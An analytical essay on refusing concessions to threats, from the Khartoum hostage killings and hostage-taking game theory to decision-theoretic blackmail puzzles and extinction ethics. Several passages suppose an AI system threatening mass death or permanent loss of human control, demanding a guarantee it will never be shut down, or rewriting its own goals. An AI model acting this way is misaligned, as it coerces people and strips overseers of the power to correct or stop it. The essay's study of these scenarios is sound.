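# Refusing concessions when the threatened harm is irreversible or catastrophic

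## How refusing concessions is supposed to work, and when it strains

A no-concessions policy is a standing rule, announced in advance, of granting nothing demanded under threat. Governments apply it mainly to hostage-taking. A kidnapper who gains nothing has no reason to kidnap again, so a government may do better over the years by refusing, even if some hostages die. Economists and security analysts developed this reasoning for threats against a few people at a time. It is much less clear that the reasoning applies to threats of mass death, destroyed infrastructure or permanent loss of human control, or to threats made by an AI system.

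The American version of the policy goes back to a crisis in Khartoum, Sudan. On 1 March 1973 gunmen from Black September, a Palestinian militant group, took hostages at a Saudi embassy reception, including the American ambassador, Cleo Noel, his deputy, George Curtis Moore, and a Belgian diplomat, Guy Eid. According to *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), a RAND commentary by the terrorism specialist Brian Jenkins, the gunmen at first demanded the release of Palestinians in Israeli prisons, members of the Baader-Meinhof gang in German ones, and Sirhan Sirhan, who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. A reporter asked President Nixon about Sirhan the next day. Nixon, in *The President's News Conference* (1973), called kidnapping a risk "that an ambassador has to take", said that an American envoy was on his way for discussions, and added, "we will not pay blackmail." The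 gunmen heard the news on the radio and shot Noel, Moore and Eid within hours.

It is uncertain whether Nixon's words caused the killings. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) stresses that the president spoke before his envoy had reached Khartoum, and that the State Department let the press know the envoy had no authority to negotiate. Robert Fritts, the diplomat sent to replace Moore, says in ADST's oral history *The Terrorist Attack on the Saudi Embassy* (2013) that nobody has proof either way, but he thinks the men were doomed from the outset. Black September had released its hostages in an earlier embassy seizure, and commentators had called it a paper tiger. Fritts thinks it went to Khartoum to kill Moore and restore its reputation.

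Either way, the episode established a rule against concessions. The United States had previously treated the safety of its diplomats as the host country's problem, and had tacitly approved when host countries gave in. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in 1969 to recover the American ambassador, and Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico and the Dominican Republic made similar trades. Jenkins (2018) points out in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that an answer to a question about one assassin became general policy without any review of the alternatives. On the day of the killings, Nixon urged all nations to take a firm stand against terrorism (*Statement on the Slaying of Two American Diplomats*, 1973). Four days later, he dedicated a plaque to 20 Foreign Service officers who had died abroad since 1967 and asked other governments to reject blackmail too (UPI, *Pres. Richard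 Nixon and William P. Rogers at the State Department*).

Khartoum came to stand for the idea that accepting a loss now is justified because refusing concessions prevents later threats. For Jenkins, the moral question is whether a government should sacrifice a few people today to protect many others in the future. He sees good arguments on both sides and says much depends on whether refusal actually prevents kidnappings. He finds only thin historical evidence that it does.

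### The basic comparison

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the target unless the target does something. A concession is anything of value that the target gives up in response. Talking is not necessarily a concession, although American officials have argued for decades over the difference between making no concessions, holding no negotiations and having no communication at all. Credibility is how likely the other side thinks it is that someone will carry out a threat, a promise or a refusal. One way to gain it is through a commitment, a step that makes it damaging or impossible to depart later from an announced course. Assurance is the threatener's promise not to do the harm if the target complies. The target's decision depends on assurance as much as on the threat, because a government that expects hostages to die in any case would gain nothing by conceding.

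These pieces fit into one comparison. Let p be the probability that the harm follows a refusal, r the probability that it follows a concession, and H the size of the harm. Let c be the cost of the concession itself, and D the value of the later threats that refusal prevents. Refusing has an expected cost of pH. Conceding has an expected cost of rH, plus c, plus the D that the target forgoes. Refusing is therefore better when

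(p − r)H < c + D

The left side is how much a concession reduces expected harm. It can be small either because the threatener is bluffing, so p is low to begin with, or because its assurance is worthless, so r is as high as p. If Fritts is right about Khartoum, both probabilities were close to one for Moore, and releasing Sirhan would have reduced the expected harm very little.

On the right side, c and D are easy to confuse. D covers only the effect on incentives, meaning the kidnappings that do not happen because would-be kidnappers expect to get nothing. Several of the reasons Jenkins gives for the American policy belong to c instead, since they would hold even if no future kidnapper learned of the deal. Ransom money buys weapons, releasing prisoners undermines the courts and may put dangerous people at large, and yielding on policy raises the question of who governs the country. These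 harms can be large. The kidnappers of James Foley, an American journalist, reportedly asked for $132 million, which RAND puts at more than 200 times what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the comparison works. Everything is measured in lives, and p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and c = 0.1 throughout.

| Threat | D | (p − r)H | c + D | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
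| One hostage | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Refuse |
| A million lives, all else unchanged | 0.9 | 400,000 | 1.0 | Concede |
| A million lives, D grown in proportion | 900,000 | 400,000 | 900,000.1 | Refuse |

With one hostage, conceding saves an expected 0.4 of a life but brings a loss equal to one life, so the government refuses. If H rises to a million and nothing else changes, the benefit of conceding is 400,000 times the loss. Conceding becomes the better choice once H passes 2.5, well below the scale of a catastrophe. As long as p is greater than r, a large enough H outweighs any fixed value of c + D.

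The rest of the dispute is about whether all else stays unchanged. The last row of the table gives one reason to doubt this. If giving in to a threat against a million people invites more threats of the same size, D grows along with H, and refusal is again the better choice. But D could also shrink, since the policy would have no one to protect if the harm left no survivors. The value of r is uncertain too, because a threatener who keeps its weapon after the first concession can come back for a second. The value of c depends entirely on what the threatener wants.

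### Lapan and Sandler's game

The comparison takes D as given, but how many later threats a refusal prevents depends on how hostage-takers respond to it. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating, by which they effectively mean never conceding. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe how the game works.

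The government moves first and decides how much to spend on protection. More spending makes it likelier that an attempt to seize hostages will fail. The terrorists then estimate two things, their chance of pulling off the seizure and their chance of getting what they demand afterwards, and they attack if the expected payoff is positive. The game can end in four ways:

- no attack takes place;
- the terrorists attack, but the seizure fails;
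- they take hostages and the government concedes;
- they take hostages and the government refuses.

The attack decision is easier to follow in symbols. Write s for the chance that a seizure succeeds and g for the chance that the government then gives in. Write W for the group's payoff from winning a concession, N for its payoff from holding hostages and getting no concession, and F for its payoff from a failed attempt. The group attacks when

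s[gW + (1 − g)N] + (1 − s)F > 0

A pledge never to concede works by lowering g. If the group believes the pledge completely, then g = 0 and W drops out of the calculation, however large it is, leaving only N and F. If both are negative, because the group can expect only prison or death, it does not act, and the government never has to sacrifice anyone to keep the pledge.

Sandler and Arce list four conditions for this result, drawn from Lapan and Sandler's analysis: the pledge is credible, neither side lacks relevant information, the terrorists gain only from winning concessions, and spending on protection is high enough to rule out a successful seizure. They consider all four suspect in practice. Jenkins, who uses case histories rather than a model, has similar doubts. He notes that kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care.

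It is easy to understand why terrorists doubted the American refusal. Washington would not pay, but it let other governments, companies and families do so, and some terrorists mistook rescues and escapes for disguised deals. All of this keeps g above zero. Protection matters most then, because if W is large, even a small chance of a concession may make an attack worthwhile unless s is very low.

The more serious problem is that some groups don't care whether the government concedes, and no pledge can change that. Hostages bring publicity and status whether or not anyone pays, and they can serve as shields against bombing. Jenkins suggests that some groups make demands they know a government will reject, to have an excuse for murder and someone else to blame. In the formula this means that N is positive. For a group that values martyrdom, F may be positive too. Such a group will attack even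 when g = 0, so the government suffers the harm that follows from refusing without having deterred the attack. *Modeling Hostage Taking* defends game theory against critics who think that the disappointing record of non-negotiation discredits it. The defence seems reasonable for Lapan and Sandler's game, which predicts disappointing results wherever the conditions for deterrence aren't met.

The remaining difficulty is that when the government makes the pledge, it does not know whom the terrorists will capture, and so does not know how much harm refusing will do. Once they take a hostage, the pledge has already failed to prevent that attack, and the government has to weigh the harm from refusing against the harm from giving in. If the hostage is important enough, refusing does more harm. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best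 one to follow once the threat has arrived.

Both of the governments best known for refusing concessions have been willing to make them. Sandler and Arce cite Israel's readiness to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974, and the Reagan administration's exchange of arms in 1985–86 for three Americans held in Lebanon. Hostage-takers can anticipate such exceptions. If they expect a government to hold firm for a minor official but give in for a classroom of children, they have a reason to target the children.

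Reputation or a binding rule might keep a government to its word. Lapan and Sandler study reputation in a version of the game with several periods, where giving in today raises g in every later round. The resulting loss may outweigh the benefit of freeing even a valuable hostage. In the basic comparison, reputation is part of D. A binding rule takes the choice away from whoever is in office when the crisis comes. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for conceding. Such a rule makes the promise to refuse more credible, but it also applies in the cases where the people who made it would most regret it.

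### What changes when the harm is a catastrophe

In the game, threatening a million people is equivalent to capturing an extremely valuable hostage, so we would expect it to put severe strain on a pledge to refuse concessions. However, "extremely valuable" can mean several different things.

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass casualties or the collapse of systems that a society depends on. Irreversible harm is a loss of any size that no later action can undo. The two often occur together, but not always. The death of one hostage, for example, is irreversible but not catastrophic. When the electricity supply collapses for months, the harm is catastrophic but only partly irreversible, because engineers can rebuild the grid but can't bring back the people who died during the outage.

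The size of the threatened harm enters the argument through H, while irreversibility affects what the target can learn and whether there are later rounds at all. Under the sacrifice logic, a government accepts a loss now in the hope of reducing losses over a long series of threats. If the policy is failing with kidnappers, the government can revise it before the next kidnapping, but it has no chance to do so if the first loss ends the series.

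Unbounded stakes are a separate matter, because they are a feature of a decision rule rather than of the world. A rule has unbounded stakes if it sets no upper limit on H, so that a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability. Suppose that a concession lowers the risk of eight billion deaths by one in a million. On a simple count of expected deaths, the concession is worth 8,000 lives. By that rule, a threatener who can name a larger harm can justify a larger concession. Whether a sensible rule should work this way is a question for decision theory.

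This section considers three threats an AI system might make: to kill large numbers of people, to destroy infrastructure, and to remove human control permanently. Mass death is both catastrophic and irreversible. Destroying infrastructure is catastrophic but partly repairable. Permanent loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that hold power. It is irreversible by definition, but its severity is hard to judge because it might begin without any deaths and would then depend on what those systems did next.

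Loss of control also differs from the other two in that it can appear on either side of the comparison. It is H if an AI system threatens to seize control unless it gets something else it wants. It is c if the system threatens some other harm unless it is given control, for instance authority over weapons or a guarantee that nobody will ever shut it down.

Aircraft hijackings offer a partial precedent. Jenkins notes that even after 1973 the standard response to hijackers was to comply, because passengers' safety came first and a change of destination did little harm. After 11 September 2001, the American government had to consider shooting down a hijacked airliner with everyone on board. Hijackers who were allowed to keep control of an aircraft could now use it to kill far more people than the passengers.

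A demand for permanent control has the same structure, and it changes the earlier calculation. Suppose, as before, that p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and a million lives are at stake, but that the concession is itself as bad as losing a million lives. Conceding now saves an expected 400,000 lives but does harm equivalent to losing 1,000,000, so refusal is better even if D is zero. The assumption that r is only 0.1 also becomes hard to defend, since people who have given up the power to stop a system cannot enforce its assurance.

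## The case for refusing whatever is threatened

Some people would refuse every demand made under threat, even with a million lives at stake. They argue that a government should choose its policy in advance and, when comparing policies, count the threats each would attract. This is the reasoning behind the no-concessions policy, and they see no reason why the size of the harm should change the answer. Someone who has a terrible weapon and wants a concession has as little reason to threaten a government that never concedes as a kidnapper has to target one that never pays ransom.

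Few people dispute that a reputation for refusing is worth having. The disagreement is about what to do when someone makes the threat anyway. Lapan and Sandler treated this as a problem of time inconsistency, which a government might solve by binding itself. Some decision theorists think a fully rational agent wouldn't have this problem, because it would refuse without being bound.

### Mechanical blackmail

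Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the standard example in *Functional Decision Theory*, adapting it from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are always right. The target receives her blackmail letter and must decide whether to pay.

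Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act can't influence. When the letter arrives, the program is already running, and the target can't change that. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so he pays. Evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, also recommends paying here. The blackmailer can predict this, so she knows it is safe to start the program. Beforehand, followers of either theory would have paid for a device that made them unable to give in.

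Causal decision theory doesn't tell people to pay every extortionist. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to ask for $1,000. He explains that he sends this letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound, so a follower of evidential decision theory pays. But paying wouldn't remove any termites (in the terms used earlier, p and r are equal), so a follower of causal decision theory keeps the money.

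Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory to replace both. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. This makes a difference when something else depends on the same function. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, when a blackmailer has an accurate model of her target, her prediction and his choice result from the same calculation.

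The target therefore compares two possible histories. If his reasoning leads him to pay, the blackmailer foresaw this and started the program, and he loses $1,000. If it leads him to refuse, she foresaw that too and left him alone, so he loses nothing. He refuses, and would do so even with the letter in his hand. Because the blackmailer never makes a mistake, he never receives the letter.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leads to the same answer by slightly different reasoning. The agent chooses a policy that specifies what to do in response to anything it might observe, and it rates each policy by the probabilities it held before observing anything. The agent still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts in different situations. But when a threat arrives, the agent still gives weight to the possible histories in which no threat arrived,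 and in most of those histories its policy of refusing kept the threatener away. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of their own theory that selects policies in this way.

### How accurate the threatener has to be

This example relies heavily on perfect prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer. Refusing then costs an average of $900, which is still less than the $1,000 that a payer loses. So their agent refuses, even when the blackmailer has made this mistake and the agent knows it is about to lose $1,000,000. They add that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This must be a slip, since refusing would then cost an average of only $110. Paying becomes the better policy above 0.1%, so they probably meant 0.11%.

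For a more general version, let a be the threatener's accuracy, meaning the chance that she correctly predicts what a given target will do. Someone whose policy is to pay receives a threat with probability a and loses c. Someone whose policy is to refuse receives a threat with probability 1 − a and loses H. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − a)H < a·c

which is the same as a > H/(H + c). For mechanical blackmail this means an accuracy above about 99.9%. The table keeps the demand at $1,000 and increases the harm.

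| Harm (H) | Accuracy needed for refusal to be the better policy | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90.9% | 1 in 11 |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 99.9999% | about 1 in a million |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999999% | about 1 in a billion |

As H grows relative to c, the required accuracy approaches certainty. In the basic comparison, a large enough H outweighed any fixed benefit from deterring later threats. This comparison also counts the benefit of deterring the current threat, but a large enough H outweighs that too unless the threatener is infallible. No one has shown that real threateners are nearly this accurate, and the terrorists who mistook rescues for secret deals clearly weren't.

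Defenders of refusal can answer that someone who threatens more harm will usually demand more. If the demand is always a tenth as bad as the harm, refusal is justified at any scale as long as the threatener is at least 91% accurate about whom to threaten. Small demands may also add up, because the threatener can repeat them for as long as she keeps the weapon. Both replies are good, but they make the case for refusal depend on what the threatener wants. Refusal does worst against someone who threatens enormous harm, asks once for something trivial, and occasionally makes mistakes about whom to threaten.

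### Gauthier and Parfit on dispositions

Philosophers were arguing about this well before functional decision theory. David Gauthier, who tried to show that self-interested people have reason to behave morally, began with promises. People can often see through each other, and they won't make agreements with someone who would break a promise whenever he would benefit, so a person is better off being trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that it is also rational for him to keep a promise that turns out to be bad for him, because the act comes from a disposition that it was rational to have.

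If Gauthier's principle works for promises, it should also work for threats. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational to withhold the coconut and die.

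Gauthier at first accepted this, but he later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. That seems to let the islander hand over the coconut, since the disposition is about to kill him. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had saved the islander's life some time before. On the revised view he should still refuse, although he has already had the benefit and dying won't add to it. Parfit also supposes that a rescue party has just landed, so giving up the coconut will lead to freedom. Gauthier would have to agree that it is now rational for the islander to get rid of his disposition if he can. Parfit sees no reason why it should be rational to act on a disposition that it is irrational to keep.

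Gauthier could say instead that a disposition justifies an act only while having the disposition is still an advantage. This gives a sensible answer about the coconut, but Parfit thinks it would ruin the argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps a person negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, he may be better off if he can stop being trustworthy long enough to break his word in secret.

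Gauthier also argued, in the case of nuclear deterrence, that anyone who accepts a policy of retaliation can't consistently reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis had denied this, and Parfit agrees with Lewis. The intention to retaliate deters an attacker, but retaliating after an attack does no good. To separate the intention from the act, Parfit uses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while it lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which is crazy even though he had good reason to make himself insane. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier continued to defend keeping costly assurances,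 but he no longer defended carrying out threats that had failed to deter.

Parfit seems to be right that a good disposition can produce irrational acts. But he doesn't deny that the islander was right to become a threat-ignorer, so there is still the practical question of which disposition to adopt. An obvious compromise is to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier replied that any exception might make the disposition less valuable before a threat is made, and Parfit grants this for the sake of argument. This matters a great deal for catastrophic threats, because anyone who knew about an exception for catastrophes would know how much they had to threaten.

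Functional decision theory is more flexible than Gauthier's early view because it considers how often the threatener makes threats that can't succeed. On the island, these lapses serve as prediction errors. If conceding means slavery, refusing may be worth a small risk of death. Once the rescuers have landed, the same man would be risking his life for one coconut, and a policy of refusing then would make sense only if lapses were extraordinarily rare.

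### Objections to functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen to him again. The victim would probably have avoided blackmail if he had been the kind of person who refuses, but he can no longer avoid it, so Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. Schwarz admits that he can't prove this from premises his opponents would accept.

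One reader replied that the victim can't be sure he is the real one. The blackmailer predicts his response by modelling him, so the person who seems to be reading the letter might exist only in her model, and then his refusal would prevent the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real one. The reader's argument has some force if the threatener runs a detailed simulation of her target, but very little if she forms a rough impression of him from his past behaviour.

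MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with no blackmailer. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected him to choose right, and would have left it out if she had expected him to choose left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The person is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor. Under functional decision theory, he should take the left box, since people who would do that almost never find a bomb in it. At these odds, paying the $100 is the better policy only for someone who values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

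MacAskill thinks that no acceptable theory could say this, because a person who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who works on updateless decision theory, replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that a decision problem must include how people come to face it. The probabilities follow from that, and given those probabilities, the policy of taking the left box does best. Demski's reply is consistent, but he assumes that a person who can see the bomb should still give weight to the cases in which there was none, and MacAskill denies this.

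Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that agents who follow functional decision theory end up with more of what they want. Schwarz says this depends on whom one compares. Among people who have already received a threat, he says, those who follow causal decision theory do far better. He agrees that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better with functional decision theory if the comparison covers whole lives, including threats that were never made, but he doesn't think this makes refusing rational. Parfit had made a similar point against Gauthier, who claimed that people would benefit from accepting his theory. A demon might reward everyone who believed that only people called Bertie in pink bow ties can act rationally, but the belief would still be false.

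Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the demon case by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do or would do, not on the theory they follow. Mechanical blackmail qualifies, since the blackmailer cares only about whether she will get her money. They concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely, and MacAskill and Schwarz both count this against them.

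The most awkward objection for governments may be MacAskill's point that a predictor doesn't have to reproduce someone's reasoning. She might know only that the person is Scottish, and that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. On what MacAskill considers the most natural reading, functional decision theory would treat her success as a mere correlation and recommend the same choice as causal decision theory. Kidnappers usually judge a government by its record and the news, so on that reading the theory gives a government no reason to refuse them except to protect its reputation, which causal decision theory might also recommend. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a rough model of the target weakens the link between prediction and choice without removing it, but they leave open how to work out what depends on what.

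Schwarz also suggests getting people to refuse by changing what they want, which leaves the theory of rational choice as it is. If a man is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, refusing is rational for him under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know about his pride will leave him alone. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI system doing this to itself. It realises that anyone who credibly threatened to kill many people could force it to change its goals, so it rewrites them to make giving in to blackmail enormously bad by its own standards, and makes sure that potential blackmailers believe it has done so. They stress that the change deters no one unless others can at least partly observe it.

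Pride is a less attractive solution when the threat is larger, because it has to outweigh the harm. To refuse when a million lives are at stake, a government's members would have to mind giving in more than they minded a million deaths. Most citizens wouldn't want leaders like that, and a threatener might doubt that such leaders exist.

### Threateners whom the policy doesn't affect

The blackmailer in Yudkowsky and Soares's example suffers as much as her target if the program runs to the end, so she has a strong reason to avoid threatening anyone who would refuse. Many real threateners have no such reason. Some of the hostage-takers discussed earlier would have acted regardless of what they expected the government to do.

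Suppose a threatener's predictions are perfect, but there is a probability q that she will make the threat regardless of what she predicts. Someone who would concede always receives the threat and loses c, the value of the concession. Someone who would refuse receives it with probability q and then suffers the threatened harm, H. Refusing is the better policy only if qH < c. If the harm is a million times as bad as the concession, conceding is the better policy once q exceeds one in a million, provided that conceding prevents the harm. Accurate prediction doesn't help the refuser here, because this kind of threatener ignores her predictions.

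Functional decision theory doesn't require anyone to refuse a threatener who can't be deterred. Refusing would deter nobody, so a target who could recognise such a threatener should pay. But if people knew that the target would do this, ordinary extortionists would have a reason to pretend to be undeterrable. Similarly, when a government with a long record of refusing receives a threat, it has some evidence that the threatener is undeterrable, since the people its policy could deter have mostly stayed away. But if it pays for that reason, it will pay nearly everyone who threatens it and will no longer have a policy of refusing.

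### Commitment races

A threatener might also make herself undeterrable on purpose. If she commits to carrying out her threat whatever the target's policy, and he learns of this before he has committed to refusing, he may decide that refusing is pointless. He would have done better to commit earlier, and because she can foresee that, she has a reason to commit earlier still. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes where this race to commit first can lead.

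The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their incentives came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. In most everyday situations they do care enough, and even a coward won't hand over his lunch money if he expects this to attract more bullies. But when the stakes are high enough, he may give in despite the damage to his reputation.

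Agents like these can gain a huge advantage by committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo adds that who commits "first" depends on how much each side has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, and not necessarily on who acts earlier. In his view, adopting an updateless decision theory is like making a great many commitments at once.

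In his main example, two AI systems each adopt the seemingly defensive policy of punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each considers the other's reasonable request a threat, and their policies lock them into all-out war. A policy of refusing all threats has the same weakness, since it needs a definition of a threat and the other side may have a different one.

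Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this and choose better commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before they have thought it through. Every delay gives someone else the chance to go first. He also argues that costly fights may not be as rare among AI systems as they are among people today. People find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. Even among people, costly fights do happen, especially where no authority can stop them.

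In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer studies her target before she starts a program that she can't stop. His refusal protects him only because she studies him first. If she started the program before studying him, and he had already made himself unable to pay, both of them would lose $1,000,000. If the program were a weapon, the policies that each side adopted for its own protection would together cause the catastrophe. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. But he recalls that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that.

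## The case for conceding to avert a catastrophe

Someone who hasn't bound himself to refuse can still decide what to do when the threat arrives. According to the second of the three positions, he should concede if that is the best way to prevent a catastrophe. People who hold this position can still accept the whole case against paying kidnappers, because that case assumes that each threat endangers only a few people and that many more threats will follow. Both assumptions may be false for a catastrophic threat.

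The sacrifice logic gives up a few people to protect many, but refusing a threat against a million people puts the many at risk. With the earlier figures (p = 0.5 and r = 0.1), refusing leads to 400,000 more expected deaths than conceding. Conceding to a later threat of the same size would still lead to 100,000 expected deaths, because the threatener might break its word. So refusing now is worthwhile only if it prevents at least four such threats. A government that regularly deals with kidnappers can expect four more kidnappings, but has much less reason to expect four more threats against a million people.

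Many moral philosophers make exceptions for catastrophes. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka mentions Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel, Richard Brandt and Michael Walzer, who hold that morality absolutely forbids certain acts but admit that preventing a catastrophe might justify them. Kavka himself assumes that when a very large number of lives depend on a choice, people should do whatever has the best consequences. He limits this to preventing great harm and serious injustice, and to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. If moral prohibitions can give way then, a rule against paying blackmailers presumably can too.

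This assumption can also support a pledge to refuse. Kavka imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. He argues that it would be right to form this intention, although retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Similarly, it might be right to pledge never to concede even if keeping the pledge would be wrong. But Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't intend to do something it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to do. If he is right, a government that would think it wrong to let a million people die can't sincerely intend to let them die, and a threatener may realise this.

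### When refusing could end the future

Refusing prevents later threats only if there is a later period. If the catastrophe would end the future altogether, the chance of having one after a refusal is 1 − p, and refusing is better when

(p − r)H < c + (1 − p)D

H is now the loss of a future in which the later threats still occur, and D is how much better that future would be without the threats that refusal prevents. The table shows how large D must be for refusal to be better. It keeps r at 0.1 and leaves out c, which was tiny in the earlier example.

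| p | D needed if the world survives the catastrophe | D needed if the catastrophe ends the future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4H | 0.8H |
| 0.6 | 0.5H | 1.25H |
| 0.9 | 0.8H | 8H |
| 0.99 | 0.89H | 89H |

In the earlier example where D grew with the threat, D was 0.9H. If the world survives the catastrophe, a D that large justifies refusing even when p is 0.99. If the catastrophe ends the future, conceding becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 0.53.

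D is also unlikely to be many times larger than H, because the world can end only once, so ten later threats to destroy it aren't ten times as bad as one. Suppose H is the entire value of the future that conceding would leave. For D to be eight times as large, conceding would have to ruin eight-ninths of what the future could have been worth. Endless extortion might be that bad, especially if each concession gave the threatener more power, but someone who refuses when p is 0.9 has to believe that it would be.

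A reputation for refusing only matters if there are further encounters. In the last round of a game like Lapan and Sandler's, conceding does no harm to a government's reputation. If both sides know which round is last, the threatener expects a concession then, whatever happened before. Refusing in the second-last round therefore can't change what happens in the last, so there is no reputational reason to refuse then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Governments usually avoid this problem with kidnappers because they never know which kidnapping will be the last. They can be less confident of another encounter when the present one might kill everyone.

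As Parfit's island story showed, a known disposition to refuse can deter even a single threat. In Kavka's example, a small country may deter a larger one from invading because it would resist even when resistance was suicidal. The small country doesn't need a record of earlier wars, but if the larger one invades anyway, the disposition has failed to deter it.

### Why a missing future counts as a loss

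So far, H has included the loss of the future, but some people doubt that this is a loss to anyone. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends the view that it matters enormously whether future generations exist. He uses this to argue that the United States should prefer non-nuclear defence to the nuclear deterrence of the time, even if disarming made Soviet domination more likely. He noted that most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, though he later added that research on nuclear winter had made extinction seem more likely. In his view, a war that left fewer people and worse lives would still be worse for future generations than Soviet rule.

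McMahan rejects the argument that people who are willing to risk death for their country should also be willing to risk nuclear destruction. He replies that someone may accept a risk to his own life only because he expects others to survive, so even if each person would risk his own life, it doesn't follow that they would all risk everyone's. The same distinction applies to hostages. Nixon could call kidnapping a risk that an ambassador has to take because the country would survive the ambassador's death.

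Another objection is that extinction would deprive future people of nothing, because they would never exist, whereas Soviet rule would harm those who did. McMahan answers with an argument from Parfit. Soviet domination would affect whom people married and when they had children, so different people would be born. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. The reason to spare future generations Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it doesn't depend on harm to particular people. McMahan thinks that, impersonally, it matters more that people have lives worth living than that they avoid Soviet rule, which probably wouldn't last forever.

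McMahan also argues that creating a person can benefit that person. Most people agree that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be so miserable that it is worse than no life. McMahan thinks the best explanation is that this would harm the person. If so, creating someone whose life is worth living benefits that person, and there is a moral reason to do it. That reason alone doesn't explain why extinction seems so much worse than failing to settle a second planet, which might prevent just as many good lives. McMahan thinks the difference is that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of people's lives today.

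Readers who reject the claim about creating people can still accept this last point, so the case for counting a missing future doesn't depend entirely on population ethics. But they may give H a much lower value than McMahan would.

### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

People facing a catastrophic threat are unlikely to know p and r exactly. Stefánsson writes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, know only which outcome is more likely, or don't know even that. In 1980 Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle for people who know only how the outcomes compare.

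Kavka's example was a superpower choosing between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a larger risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. As McMahan quotes it, the principle applies when the chooser has no reliable figures for the relevant probabilities or values but can confidently rank them. Kavka says it is then rational to choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster. Disaster here means any disaster, so the principle can favour an option that makes the worst one more likely.

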